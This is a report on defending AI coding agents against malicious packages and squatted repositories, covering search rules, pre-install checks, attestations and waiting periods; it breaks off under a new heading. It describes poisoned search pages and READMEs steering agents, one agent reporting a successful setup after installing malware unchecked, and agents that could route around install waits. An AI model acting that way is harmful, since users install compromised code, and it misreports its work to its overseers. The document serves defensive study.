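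The harness can inspect terminal commands for downloads, but it will miss any made inside a script. Blocking individual programs isn't enough either. ZeroClaw, one of the assistants in Spira's tests, blocks outgoing connections from a common download program, but the planted skill still sent data out through the user's browser.

It is more reliable to remove the agent's direct network access and have the harness download permitted code for it. A simple domain filter is too coarse. Encryption hides the part of the address after the domain, so a filter that allows github.com allows every repository there.

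### When the wrong project exists too

A search can confirm that a project exists without confirming that it is the one the user wants. In the Gemini CLI tests, the agent gave roughly 234 wrong addresses, of which about 130 pointed to accounts that nobody had registered. Spira and colleagues classed the other 104 or so as real repositories that the user hadn't meant. Checking for existence would therefore have caught just over half of the errors.

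All seven wrong addresses that Gemini CLI gave after a search were in the second group, as one would expect, since a search mostly returns things that exist. An existence check therefore can't catch the errors that remain after a compulsory search.

Suppose a squatter registers the librepods name that models most often invent. Once the search tool's index includes the new repository, a search may return both it and the genuine one, and the download tool will accept either because both were among the results. Comparing their contents may not help, because an attacker could fill the fake repository with a copy of the real project, as Spira and colleagues did for part of their study, and then add a single harmful file.

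A repository's owner and history are harder to copy. The genuine librepods had about 26,000 stars, whereas a new copy starts with none. The harness can show the owner, creation date and star count next to each result, and can stop to ask the user when several results have the same name. These details aren't conclusive, because the user may want the less popular project. But they let the model or the user compare the results, which a command written from memory doesn't.

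### Planted search results

If agents can download only what a search returns, attackers have more reason to manipulate searches. *Poisoning the Well*, a study by the software company Salesforce, measured how easily planted pages mislead agents that answer questions. The researchers used two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and wrote pages that supported a chosen wrong answer. When they inserted such a page directly into the search results, the agents gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time.

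In a more realistic test, the agents did their own searches in a collection of more than 100,000 ordinary documents mixed with 641 planted pages. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. Pages that addressed only separate facts from each question, which an attacker could write without knowing the exact question, still succeeded 18.5% of the time.

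These rates probably overstate the danger for a well-known project. The questions were hard, and the larger model answered only about a fifth of them correctly even without interference, so it seldom had a good answer to weigh against the planted one. A search for a famous repository should return plenty of pages that point to the right owner, but there may be hardly any for a project that appeared last week.

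Telling the agent to double-check is a weak remedy. Salesforce found that after agents came across a planted page, they searched less and reported more confidence in their answers. They often looked for support, failed to find it and gave the planted answer anyway. A harness therefore shouldn't use the model's stated confidence to decide whether a result is safe.

In the ClawHub tests, stand-ins outranked three genuine skills, so a matching rule would have refused the skill the user wanted in those cases. When Spira and colleagues reported their findings, ClawHub replied in May 2026 that it was considering having assistants search for a skill and then verify its details before installing it. ClawHub might also reserve risky names so that nobody else could register them. For those three skills, the protection would have to come from the verification or the reserved names.

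### Addresses supplied by a file

When an agent reads a README that contains a second repository's address, that address enters the conversation. If the rule accepts any address that has already appeared there, whoever wrote the README can permit downloads from that repository.

Willison (2025) raised this objection when Anthropic released its web fetch tool. Applications often paste outside text into what the model receives as the user's message, and the tool also accepts addresses from the results of a developer's other tools, which can include a coding agent's file reader. The rule still protects against leaks, because Claude can't add private data to an address, but it doesn't show that the user chose the address.

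The harness therefore needs to record where each address came from. Addresses that the user typed can go straight onto the permitted list, while those from files should need a separate search. Pasted text remains a problem because the harness may not be able to distinguish it from typed text.

Even a separate search has limited value here. If a README names an attacker's repository, the agent can search for that exact name and find it, because the repository exists. When the user asked for librepods, the harness could at least compare the result with the request, but there is no such request to compare with when only the README mentions a package. That package's registry, source and version need to be checked, whatever the search returns.

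### Projects too new to find

A project published this morning may not be in any web index yet. The agent can't download it under a strict matching rule, and the user may get a warning under OpenAI's rule. Private repositories, which companies use every day, never appear in a public index.

Searching GitHub or a package registry directly solves much of this, because their records are more up to date than a general web index. The agent can also search private repositories if it has permission to see them. However, these searches also find a squatter's repository sooner. A slow index acts as an accidental waiting period for new projects, both genuine and squatted.

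For a single new project, the user can supply the full address. This is safe only if the user got it from a good source, such as the project's own website, and not from the agent's earlier answer.

### Delay and refused requests

The rule adds one search for each project whose full address the user hasn't given. In the Cursor tests, agents already searched in about two-thirds of the runs that produced a usable address, so a compulsory search would have delayed the other third. Spira and colleagues did not measure how long a search takes.

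Reading whole pages adds to the cost. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes up about 2,500 tokens, the small pieces of text that vendors charge for, and a large documentation page about 25,000. A harness can avoid most of this cost by passing on only each result's address, owner, description and date. If a project has dozens of dependencies, searching the web for each one would be slow, and a program that queries the registry directly suits such a project better.

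Safety is another reason to keep unnecessary pages away from the model. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that fetching a relevant web page made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised harmful compliance by 25% on average. The study did not involve downloads, so it shows only that adding outside text to a model's input can have side effects.

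The Gemini CLI results suggest roughly how many legitimate requests a compulsory search might leave unfulfilled. The agent searched in 74 runs and gave no address in 14 of them (19%). Twelve of those 14 involved Kronos or Archon, names that other projects also use. The sample is small and the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is old, so a current agent may do better.

Frequent refusals can also weaken other checks. OpenAI warns that false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking. It helps if the agent can handle most refusals itself. Anthropic's tool returns an error to Claude, which continues working and can run a search. If that search finds nothing, or finds several projects with the same name, the agent can ask the user for the owner's name or a link. An agent working overnight has nobody to ask, so it should leave the project uninstalled and report the problem.

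## Checking name, source and version by a fixed rule

A search gives an agent an address, but the code there may not be what it seems. Many projects publish evidence that would help the agent judge. A signed release comes with a cryptographic signature, which anyone with the project's public key can use to confirm that the maintainers produced the file. A build attestation, or provenance, is a signed statement from the system that built the release, recording which source code it used. A component list, or software bill of materials, names the software's parts.

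### What agents check unprompted

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether agents use such evidence. Shan made nine copies of each of six research-software projects and asked agents to install them. One copy had no added evidence. The other eight had, respectively, a signature, an attestation, a component list, a statement of the project's official channels, all four together, a signature from the wrong identity, an attestation from the wrong identity, and contradictory metadata. The main test had 1,920 trials with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a small open Qwen model. Shan deposited the full analysis plan before the first trial, so the analysis could not be chosen afterwards to make the results look better.

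The agent opened any of this evidence before installing in only 9 of the 1,920 trials, and all nine used Sonnet 5. It never ran a command to verify what it had opened, so a forged signature worked as well as a genuine one. More capable models did no better. In a smaller test of three others, the agent opened some evidence in one of 194 trials. Claude Fable 5, which cost about a dollar per trial, opened none in 50 trials.

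Half of the main trials used a harness that required approval before every command. The agent opened evidence in 3 of those 960 trials and in 6 of the 960 without approval, a difference too small to be meaningful. The approver was a script that granted all 4,498 requests. The result shows that having to ask for approval doesn't prompt an agent to check the evidence, but it doesn't show what would happen if a person refused or wanted to see the evidence.

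The agents installed from a copy already on the machine, in a container with no network access, so they couldn't consult a public log of signatures. About two-thirds of their install commands failed, mostly because the container couldn't fetch other packages the projects needed, but Shan counted the decision to run the command whether or not it worked. An agent may also have less reason to check a folder the user supplied than a package from a stranger, so the rate for real downloads could be higher, though it would have to be many times higher to offer any protection.

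### Bad names, bad sources and old versions

Bagmar and Saraf let agents install from live registries. They built twelve scenarios, each a small Python project with a trap in its documentation, code or settings, and ran them on nine pairings of a harness with a model. The harnesses were Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor, and there were seven models in all. An agent caught a trap only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing. These are the totals for the main traps across the nine pairings:

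| Trap | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled name in the project's dependency file | 270 of 270 |
| Misspelled name in the README | 268 of 270 |
| Misspelled name with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 |
| Plausible variant of a real name | 217 of 270 |
| Private registry that also offers a fake copy of a well-known package | 55 of 90 |
| Additional registry at an outside web address | 30 of 90 |
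| Additional registry hidden in the dependency file | 25 of 90 |
| Additional registry on the user's own machine | 17 of 90 |
| Version with a published flaw | 0 of 270 |
| Error message that recommends an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

The agents were good at spotting suspicious package names but poor at spotting most untrustworthy sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect the training data is the cause, because security advisories often list misspelled package names, while the option that adds a registry is routine and seldom malicious. No agent refused a version with a published flaw, although the models could recite the same flaws when asked directly.

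Changing only the harness could reverse a result. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the registry on the user's own machine in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. With the registry at an outside address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and in all 10 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command and the second to security instructions built into Copilot CLI. Both explanations are plausible, but the two harnesses differ in many ways, so the comparison shows only that the harness matters. Anyone choosing a product should ask for test results from the exact harness and model they plan to use.

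When Opus noticed the local registry, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked the files and found code that searched for passwords and keys. Sonnet, in one of its failed runs, never opened the package and reported a successful setup. Yet Sonnet was capable of the check, since it found the malicious package in all 10 runs when a user asked afterwards for a quick security review.

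In 68 of the 91 runs where agents tried to install a bad name, they pointed out the problem afterwards, when an install script could already have run. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code named the published flaw in 28 of 30 runs, each time after installing the flawed version. A late warning is less serious in that case, because the flawed version does no harm until somebody exploits it, and the user still has time to upgrade.

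Security instructions help with the risks they mention. Bagmar and Saraf tested increasingly specific wordings on three OpenAI models in Codex, with 15 runs for each wording. The catch rate for the hidden registry rose from 0% with no instruction to 33% with a reminder to be careful, 87% with an instruction to verify names and sources, and 93% with an explicit rule about registries. None of these wordings changed the catch rate for the flawed version. In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, an instruction to check versions against known flaws raised refusals from 2 in 10 runs to 10 in 10. A user could put all these instructions in an agent's instruction file, but each new kind of trap would need its own line.

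### A pre-install check, step by step

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends verifying a package between the agent's proposal and the install command, a step that existing controls don't reliably cover. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program of about 400 lines that does this for Claude Code. It uses a hook, a point at which the harness runs a program of the user's choice before the agent's command goes ahead. A complete check of this kind has five steps:

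1. Work out what the command would install. The command may contain only the name of a dependency file, so the program has to open that file and then find the packages that those packages need in turn. It must do this without running any of their code. Bagmar and Saraf's version reads only the command and the files it mentions, and they recommend that a production version test the complete list.
2. Test each name. The program looks the name up in the registry and compares it with the names of popular packages. A name fails if it doesn't exist or if it differs from a popular one by a single slip.
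3. Compare the registry with an approved list. An address in the command, the dependency file or the installer's settings can redirect the download, so the program has to collect addresses from all three. Bagmar and Saraf's list contains only PyPI's own addresses, and a company would add its private registry.
4. Look up the exact version in a database of known flaws. Their program uses OSV, a public database, and objects only if a fixed release exists, since otherwise upgrading wouldn't help.
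5. Allow, refuse or ask. If every test passes, the command runs. A nonexistent name or an unencrypted registry justifies a refusal, and so does a flaw with an available fix, in which case the refusal can include the version to use instead. An unfamiliar registry or an unusually new package may be legitimate, so the program can put those cases to the user, provided that the user is paying attention.

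Bagmar and Saraf's program has a simpler last step. It blocks the command if any test fails and returns the reasons to the agent, which can correct the command or inform the user. Ordinary auditing tools query much of the same data but run after the packages are installed. The agent may also fail to pass their reports on to the user. When npm printed its own warnings after installing 20 flawed packages, Opus 4.8 told the user about all 20 and GPT-5.5 about one.

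Bagmar and Saraf tested the program on eleven attacks, and it stopped ten, including the flawed version that every agent had installed. But they had designed it with those attacks in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle attacks they hadn't thought of. They also didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

The name and source tests raised false alarms on 5 of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages, each because its name is one letter away from another real package's. A project may need a hundred packages, and if false alarms were equally likely for every package, about 40% of such projects would trigger at least one. Recording each exception once helps, since the same package will trip the same test every time.

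### Checking the dependency list as the agent writes it

An agent can also add a package without running an install command, by writing the name and version into the project's dependency file. YUL, the program by Sharma and colleagues, intercepts that edit before it reaches the disk. It looks up each package in its registry and rejects the edit if a package doesn't exist, if the chosen version isn't the latest release, or if the chosen range of versions doesn't include the latest release. The agent receives a message with the right version and tries again. YUL also checks install commands that specify a version.

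Acting on the file matters most for GitHub Actions, where both agents had always written outdated versions and there is no install command for a check to intercept. With YUL, across six kinds of package, Opus 5.5 ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs in which it first wrote an outdated one, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 52 of 54. YUL also blocked an invented package when the researchers told the agent to add it without looking it up.

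Two of the five failures happened because DeepSeek treated YUL's message as untrustworthy. The message recommended releases newer than the model's training data, and DeepSeek reasoned that they didn't exist and that the message might be a prompt injection. The same suspicion appeared in 11 DeepSeek runs, most of which still ended up with the right version, and in no Opus runs. Claude Code marks such messages as coming from a hook and instructs the model to treat them as the user's own, whereas OpenCode, the other harness, returns the text as an ordinary tool error. Anyone who writes a check should therefore make sure that the harness shows the model where the check's messages come from.

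In two other failures, Opus declared a package in an uncommon part of the file format that YUL doesn't read. YUL can be extended to read that part, but some older Python projects build their dependency lists with code, and no fixed program can handle every way of doing so. In the last failure, Opus deliberately kept an older version for compatibility.

Requiring the latest release is also a security risk, because that is the one an attacker replaces. While the malicious versions of agent-framework were on PyPI, this rule could have rejected a clean older version and directed the agent to a malicious one. Bagmar and Saraf's program accepts older versions with no known flaws, so it can be combined with a rule that rejects very recent releases.

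### Lockfiles and approved lists

A lockfile records the exact version of every package that a project uses, including indirect dependencies, and usually a fingerprint of each file. An agent that installs strictly from an existing lockfile won't download later releases. The risk comes when the agent adds a package or regenerates the lockfile, because npm then picks up new versions wherever the project accepts a range. The harness should treat every change to a lockfile as a new download and run the full check. A lockfile that comes with a stranger's repository needs the same check, since the stranger chose its contents.

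Some developers instead fix the exact versions of only the packages that their project names directly. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated a year of updates on npm and found that this is a poor defence against malicious releases. It brought no protection and could increase exposure in projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, which made up about a quarter of the GitHub repositories they studied. Indirect dependencies can still update, and fixing the versions of direct ones can make npm install more copies of them. A package also cannot pass its lockfile on to the projects that use it.

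An approved-package list is stricter because the harness refuses any package that somebody hasn't already vetted. This stops invented names, misspellings and unknown registries, but somebody has to review a request each time an agent needs a new package. The entries should specify exact versions. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a case involving axios, a widely used JavaScript package. A security rule in pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, refused a genuine release, version 0.30.3. A user who responded by exempting every version of axios from the rule would also have admitted 0.30.4, which an attacker had published. Santos-Grueiro found 290 public repositories that exempt whole packages.

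### Rules about signatures and attestations

The pnpm rule automates a check that Shan's agents didn't make. Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. The reasoning is that an attacker with a stolen password often uploads a release by hand, so the release lacks the attestation that the project's usual build system would have produced.

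Santos-Grueiro replayed the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 past attacks, and it flagged 17. The rule can work only where a project has published such evidence before, and in a wider census of npm malware, 17.5% of the attacked packages had done so. Requiring an attestation from every package isn't practical yet, because among packages with regular releases, about half of the popular ones on npm and a quarter of a broader sample had one.

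The rule also blocks genuine software, including the latest version of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. Most of these failures occurred because a maintainer had manually published an update to an older version, which can look the same as an attack when judged only by the registry's records. One security fix, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages, and 994 of the repositories that use the rule now make an exception for it.

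A package can have a valid attestation and still be unsafe. *Kettle* (2026), which describes a system for producing attestations, acknowledges that an attested build will reproduce a backdoor in the source code. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that signatures, attestations and component lists don't record which registry delivered a package. A check therefore still has to compare the registry with an approved list.

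### What passes every rule

A newly hijacked release can pass the name, source and version tests, as agent-framework's would have, and some hijacked releases also have valid attestations. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript tools. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that they used the project's own release system, so the attestations were genuine. In June, attackers planted backdoors in 32 packages in Red Hat's official section of npm, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (2026). Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) reports that the hijacked release system produced valid attestations there too. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) described a further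 case.

An approved list of names or publishers would have let these attacks through, and so would the pnpm rule. The rule flagged none of the 119 malicious versions in Santos-Grueiro's census that attackers sent through a project's own release system. Databases of known flaws can also omit malicious packages. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes eight such packages, some of which were missing from published advisories. Requiring a minimum release age is more useful here because it gives others time to find the problem.

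A plausible name can also pass a fixed check if somebody has registered it. Bagmar and Saraf's program missed one attack, an error message recommending an unrelated package on PyPI. The package existed and came from an approved registry, and its name wasn't a near-misspelling of a popular one. The agents refused it in all 90 runs, partly because none of the project's dependency files listed it. A program could check those files too, but the check would fail if an attacker had written the dependency file.

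The invented name react-codeshift would be harder for both, since it came from skills that agents were supposed to follow and is more than one small change away from either of the tools it resembles. If an attacker had registered it, a check like Bagmar and Saraf's, adapted to npm, would have flagged it as unusually new during its first thirty days. After that, it would probably have passed the name, source and version tests.

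Like a guarded download tool, a pre-install check has no effect on code that arrives by other routes. Bagmar and Saraf's program covers only pip's install command, so it misses other commands, such as one that fetches packages without naming them. According to GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026), npm version 12 closes one such route by default, blocking dependencies that point to a git repository or a web address instead of the registry. To cover the remaining routes, the harness must again control the network connection.

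Scanning the package's contents is another option, but the results depend heavily on the scanner. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 ordinary npm packages. The best tool had a combined score of 96% for finding malware and avoiding false alarms. Apart from the two leading tools, detection rates ranged from 44% to 99%, and about half of the least precise tool's alarms were false. Malware is hard to identify because a build script and a backdoor can use the same system functions. Tools that analyse only code could not detect about 21% of the malware, because the attack was in another part of the package.

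*Preflight* (2026) proposes testing a release's behaviour instead. Its system runs the release in isolation, calling the functions that the user's program relies on, and compares its behaviour with that of the previous version. This test could catch a hijacked release with valid attestations, for example if it starts reading stored passwords, but only if the malicious code runs during the test.

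## Warnings and waiting periods for new or little-known sources

A hijacked release can pass every test of name, source and version, but its recent release date is a warning sign in the first hours. A squatter's repository usually looks new too, and has almost no users. A thin-history warning shows the user that a source is new, little used or unverified, and the user decides what to do. A waiting period automatically blocks any release younger than a chosen age.

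### Signs of a thin history

A project's age shows how long other people have had to notice something wrong with it. Registries record when each release appeared, and GitHub records when each repository was created. The dates inside a git history are weaker evidence because they come from the computer of whoever made each change. *CHASE* (2026), which describes a system for analysing malicious PyPI packages, notes that PyPI lets new owners take over unmaintained packages, so a new owner can inherit an old package's age. It also mentions a package that stole cloud access keys and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024, so age means little if nobody is examining the package. An age check also flags every honest new project.

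A download count shows how often computers have fetched a package's files, not how many people chose it. Mirrors and scanners add to the count, as they did for Eriksen's empty react-codeshift package, and a publisher can raise it with automated downloads. Mistaken downloads also count, as with the stub package "sklearn". The key-stealing package had 37,100 downloads by the time it was discovered. Many legitimate packages, however, have almost no users. Santos-Grueiro drew a random sample of 997 packages from those most recently updated on npm, excluding popular ones, and 28.4% had no downloads in the previous month.

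GitHub stars show that people have bookmarked a repository, but they can be bought. *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the suspected fake stars promoted short-lived malware repositories. A publisher can also link a package to an unrelated famous repository, so a check should count the repository's stars only if an attestation connects the two. Some honest projects have few stars, such as small libraries that people use only through other packages and never look up.

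The publisher's record shows what an account has released before and for how long. It fails as a safeguard when an attacker takes over the account. Santos-Grueiro could identify or infer the publisher of 21 malicious npm releases from past attacks, and all 21 came from an account that had published the package before. Legitimate packages, however, do change publishers. In samples of ordinary release histories, a check for new publishers raised 131 alerts because a package had moved to an unfamiliar account. Another 68 alerts came from npm packages whose maintainers had improved their security by switching from a personal account to trusted publishing, in which a registered build system uploads the releases.

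Missing verification can mean that a publisher lacks a marketplace's badge or that a release lacks an attestation. Many legitimate npm packages have no attestations, so a warning about every release without one would appear constantly. A release with a valid attestation can still be unsafe, as in the TanStack attack.

An attacker who hijacks an established project inherits its history. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios from its lead maintainer's account. The package had over 100 million weekly downloads, and 174,000 other npm packages depended on it, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026). The project's age, downloads and publisher would all have looked normal. The two releases stood out because they were new and, as Santos-Grueiro found, lacked the evidence of origin that earlier axios releases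 had. Maintainers' accounts are hard to protect because attackers trick their owners. Willison (2026) relays a warning from the security team for Rust packages about fake video calls in which attackers get maintainers to install something or run a command. This trick led to an attack on the arrayref package in August 2026.

### Popular projects that also look new

Models most often get the owner wrong for projects that appeared after their training data ended, and those projects have short histories even when thousands of people use them. The repository oh-my-opencode dates from 3 December 2025, and Spira and colleagues found that it had about 51,000 stars within about seven months. In the memory test, no model named the right owner for it or for antigravity-manager, which is a week older.

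A warning based on age alone could fire for both a genuine project and a squatter's copy of it. A user who has already seen the warning on the genuine project has little reason to take it more seriously on the copy. Showing the two projects' star counts side by side would help more. An attacker could narrow the gap with fake stars, but would need a lot of them.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

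Malicious packages are rare among the packages people install, so even a warning that catches all of them can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a company adds 1,000 new dependencies, of which 2 are malicious. Its warning fires for both, and also for 10% of the 998 legitimate ones, which is about 100. Only 2 of the roughly 102 warnings are real, so someone who dismissed every warning without reading it would be right about 98% of the time.

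The warning in the example already catches every malicious package, so making it more sensitive wouldn't help. It needs to raise fewer false alarms. If it fired for 1% of the honest packages, staff would see about 12 warnings and one in six would be real, which is probably worth a few minutes each. For a warning based on downloads, even a 10% false alarm rate may be too optimistic, because many of the npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's sample had no downloads. That share isn't directly comparable to the 10%, though, because people presumably install obscure packages less often than a random sample would suggest.

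Research on browsers gives some idea of how people respond to warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Users heeded most malware and phishing warnings, clicking past about a tenth of Firefox's and a quarter of Chrome's, but they clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates.

People heed warnings less as they see them more often. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people dismiss the same dialog box repeatedly, then changed its text. The share who responded to the change was about a third as large after many repetitions as after few. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) studied a situation closer to software installation, in a three-week field experiment with the permission warnings people see when they install phone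 apps. Participants heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

None of these people were developers adding packages, but there is no obvious reason why developers would be immune. OpenAI's unverified-link warning and the approval requests of coding agents have the same weakness. A harness can reduce the number of warnings by showing one only when two signs appear together, such as a new package with a name that resembles an older one. It can also replace the warning with a waiting period before a new release can be used.

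### How a waiting period works

The installer gets a list of a package's versions and their publication times from the registry. It discards versions younger than the chosen minimum age and installs the newest remaining one that fits the project's requirements. Willison tried this with pip three days after publishing version 0.31 of LLM, a command-line tool. When he asked for a version at least four days old, pip installed 0.30.

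For an established package, a false alarm usually means using a slightly older version for a few days, and nobody has to step in. The agent doesn't have to remember anything, because the commands that normally fetch the newest version now fetch the newest one that has passed the waiting period.

Waiting periods began as a way to avoid broken software. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Renovate, an update service that added a waiting-period setting in 2019 because npm let publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours. Security became the main reason in 2025. InfoQ (2026) credits this change to an influential post by William Woodruff, who examined ten prominent attacks and found that in eight of them the opportunity for attack lasted less than a week.

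The main installers now offer the setting in slightly different forms:

| Installer | Wait by default | How the user sets it | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | None | Number of days | Package names or name patterns |
| pnpm, version 11 onwards | One day | Number of minutes | Names, patterns or exact versions |
| pip, version 26.1 onwards | None | Number of days, or a fixed date | None in the option itself |
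| uv | None | A duration such as "1 week", or a fixed date | By package or by registry |

Recent versions of Yarn, another JavaScript installer, also wait about a day by default, according to JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*. A fixed date, unlike a duration, makes the installer choose from the same releases every time. This is useful for repeating an old installation, but the date doesn't move forward as new releases appear.

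The wait also covers indirect dependencies. pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* states that its setting applies to all dependencies, including indirect ones. A software executive quoted by ReversingLabs, a security vendor, is therefore wrong about pnpm when he or she claims that waiting periods apply only to what a developer explicitly installs. npm deliberately limits an exemption to the named package, whose own dependencies still have to wait, according to npm's *Config*.

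pnpm's default has a weakness that matters for squatted names. If no version of a package is old enough, pnpm installs one that is too young, so that the installation can succeed. A name that somebody registered this morning has only young versions, and the default one-day wait doesn't stop it. Release notes in NewReleases' *npm pnpm 11.1.3* add that pnpm also writes the young version into the project's list of exemptions. If the user sets the wait explicitly, even to the same one day, pnpm becomes strict and refuses. Anyone relying on pnpm should therefore write the setting out instead of trusting the default. npm has no default, but once the user chooses an age it reports an error when nothing is old enough.

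The installers also treat missing dates differently, which affects companies with private registries. By default, pnpm skips the age check when a registry doesn't supply publication times. In pip, the option has no effect without upload times. According to its maker, Astral, uv treats an undated file as unavailable unless the user has made an exception for that package or registry.

uv's error messages don't mention that the age limit excluded anything, and uv behaves as if the newer files didn't exist. A person who has set the limit can work out what happened. An agent might conclude that it has the wrong package name and try another, or fetch the code from GitHub, which would defeat the purpose. The harness can prevent this confusion by telling the agent that a wait is in force and what to do when it blocks something.

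An agent with a terminal can also change the settings. npm gives a project's configuration file priority over the user's, so a downloaded repository can set a shorter wait, and a command-line option overrides both. The harness should check each release's age itself or keep these settings out of the agent's reach. A company can also delay new releases at the server its machines install packages from. The community-run Ruby package server gem.coop has a test version that delays new releases by 48 hours, regardless of the user's installer settings.

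### Who uses the setting

Datadog Security Labs report that half of the organisations in a February 2026 survey of software practices had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. For JavaScript applications, the figure was 54%.

Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates. Between July 2025 and April 2026, when waiting was optional, 135 of them adopted a waiting period. About two-thirds of the general delays were seven days. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from a program that checks configuration files. Apparently many maintainers were willing to wait but needed something to prompt them.

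Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing an update. GitHub chose three days to get past the period in which most attacks are active without holding updates back too long, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*. The wait doesn't apply when a developer or agent runs an installer directly, so delaying those installs requires the installer's own setting.

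### What a wait would have kept out

Santos-Grueiro tested waits of different lengths on the same 41 malicious releases used to test pnpm's rule about weaker evidence of origin. The releases came from 12 attacks, ten on npm and two on PyPI, from 2018 to March 2026. Santos-Grueiro included an attack only if a public advisory or post-mortem named the malicious versions of an existing package and attributed them to a stolen account or publishing token. Where a campaign hit a great many packages, Santos-Grueiro took only one or two of them.

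The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. A three-day wait would have done as well as a seven-day wait, since the longest known time online was 2.5 days. A one-day wait would have kept out every malicious release in 10 of the 12 attacks.

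The removal times are rough. Sources give the exact time for 17 releases and only a latest possible time for 20, and Santos-Grueiro inferred the time for another three. A latest possible time can only overstate how long a release was online, so most of this imprecision can only make the waiting period look less effective than it is.

The choice of cases probably makes waiting periods look more effective than they are. Attacks get public write-ups when they hit well-known packages, which many people and scanners watch, and a release that nobody has caught can't appear in the collection. Santos-Grueiro's wider census partly corrects this. It uses every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026 and keeps only the packages that had an established history before the attack, which gives 4,229 malicious versions. An advisory appeared within a day for 76% of those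 versions, within seven days for 83% and within 30 days for 90%.

Advisories often come out after the registry has removed a release, so the share that a one-day wait would have kept out is probably higher than 76%. The census can't include undiscovered malware, but among known hijackings of established npm packages, a one-day wait would have kept out most of the malicious releases, and a week would have kept out modestly more.

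The five releases that a one-day wait would have missed came from two packages, eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core. pnpm's rule about weaker evidence flags all five. The rule misses most hijacked releases on its own, but it is a useful addition to a short wait because it catches the ones that lasted longest.

### When the new release is an urgent fix

A waiting period also delays fixes. John Strand, who owns a security company, told ReversingLabs that delaying every new dependency could create security problems, because a new version may contain a fix that users need immediately. Shigeoka (2025), in *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates*, describes a project that had this problem with a one-day wait and solved it by adding an exemption.

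Some tools automatically exempt security fixes from the wait. Dependabot's three-day wait doesn't apply to security updates. Hex, the installer for the Elixir language, lifts the wait for a package if the version in use has a published advisory. An advisory is a better trigger than the release notes, since an attacker can call any release an urgent fix. npm, by contrast, keeps the vulnerable version if the wait blocks a repair that its audit command would install. It prints a warning and reports failure, and the user can then exempt the package or shorten the wait.

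Willison's reply to the objection is to follow security advisories closely, which is reasonable for a team with somebody to do it. For an agent working unattended, the harness could check each blocked release against an advisory database and allow the ones that fix a known flaw. As with pnpm's rule about evidence of origin, each exemption should cover only that exact version.

Waiting periods are also inconvenient. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a project whose automated checks failed because caniuse-lite, an indirect dependency, gets a new version almost every day. Frequent failures like this tempt people to turn off the waiting period entirely. Exempting only the package that causes them is less risky, although it leaves that package unprotected.

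### If everybody waits

A waiting period can help even if everyone observes it, because security companies can scan new releases as they appear, without waiting for a victim. *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”*, a post by Python's security developer-in-residence, describes the benefit of waiting as coming from people who report, assess and remove malware, mostly within hours of its upload. If victims did most of the detecting, universal waiting would be a serious problem, because the malware might go unnoticed until the wait ended and the attack would only be postponed.

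That answers most of the objection. Some malware, though, can be detected only when it runs in a real project, and it could take longer to find if fewer projects install new releases early. The 12 attacks Santos-Grueiro examined can't show how large this effect is, because they all happened before Dependabot made waiting its default. The hijacked agent-framework release of November 2026 stayed on PyPI for only about an hour, which is mildly reassuring. But pip has no default wait, so many people were presumably still installing new Python releases immediately.

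### Attackers who can outlast the wait

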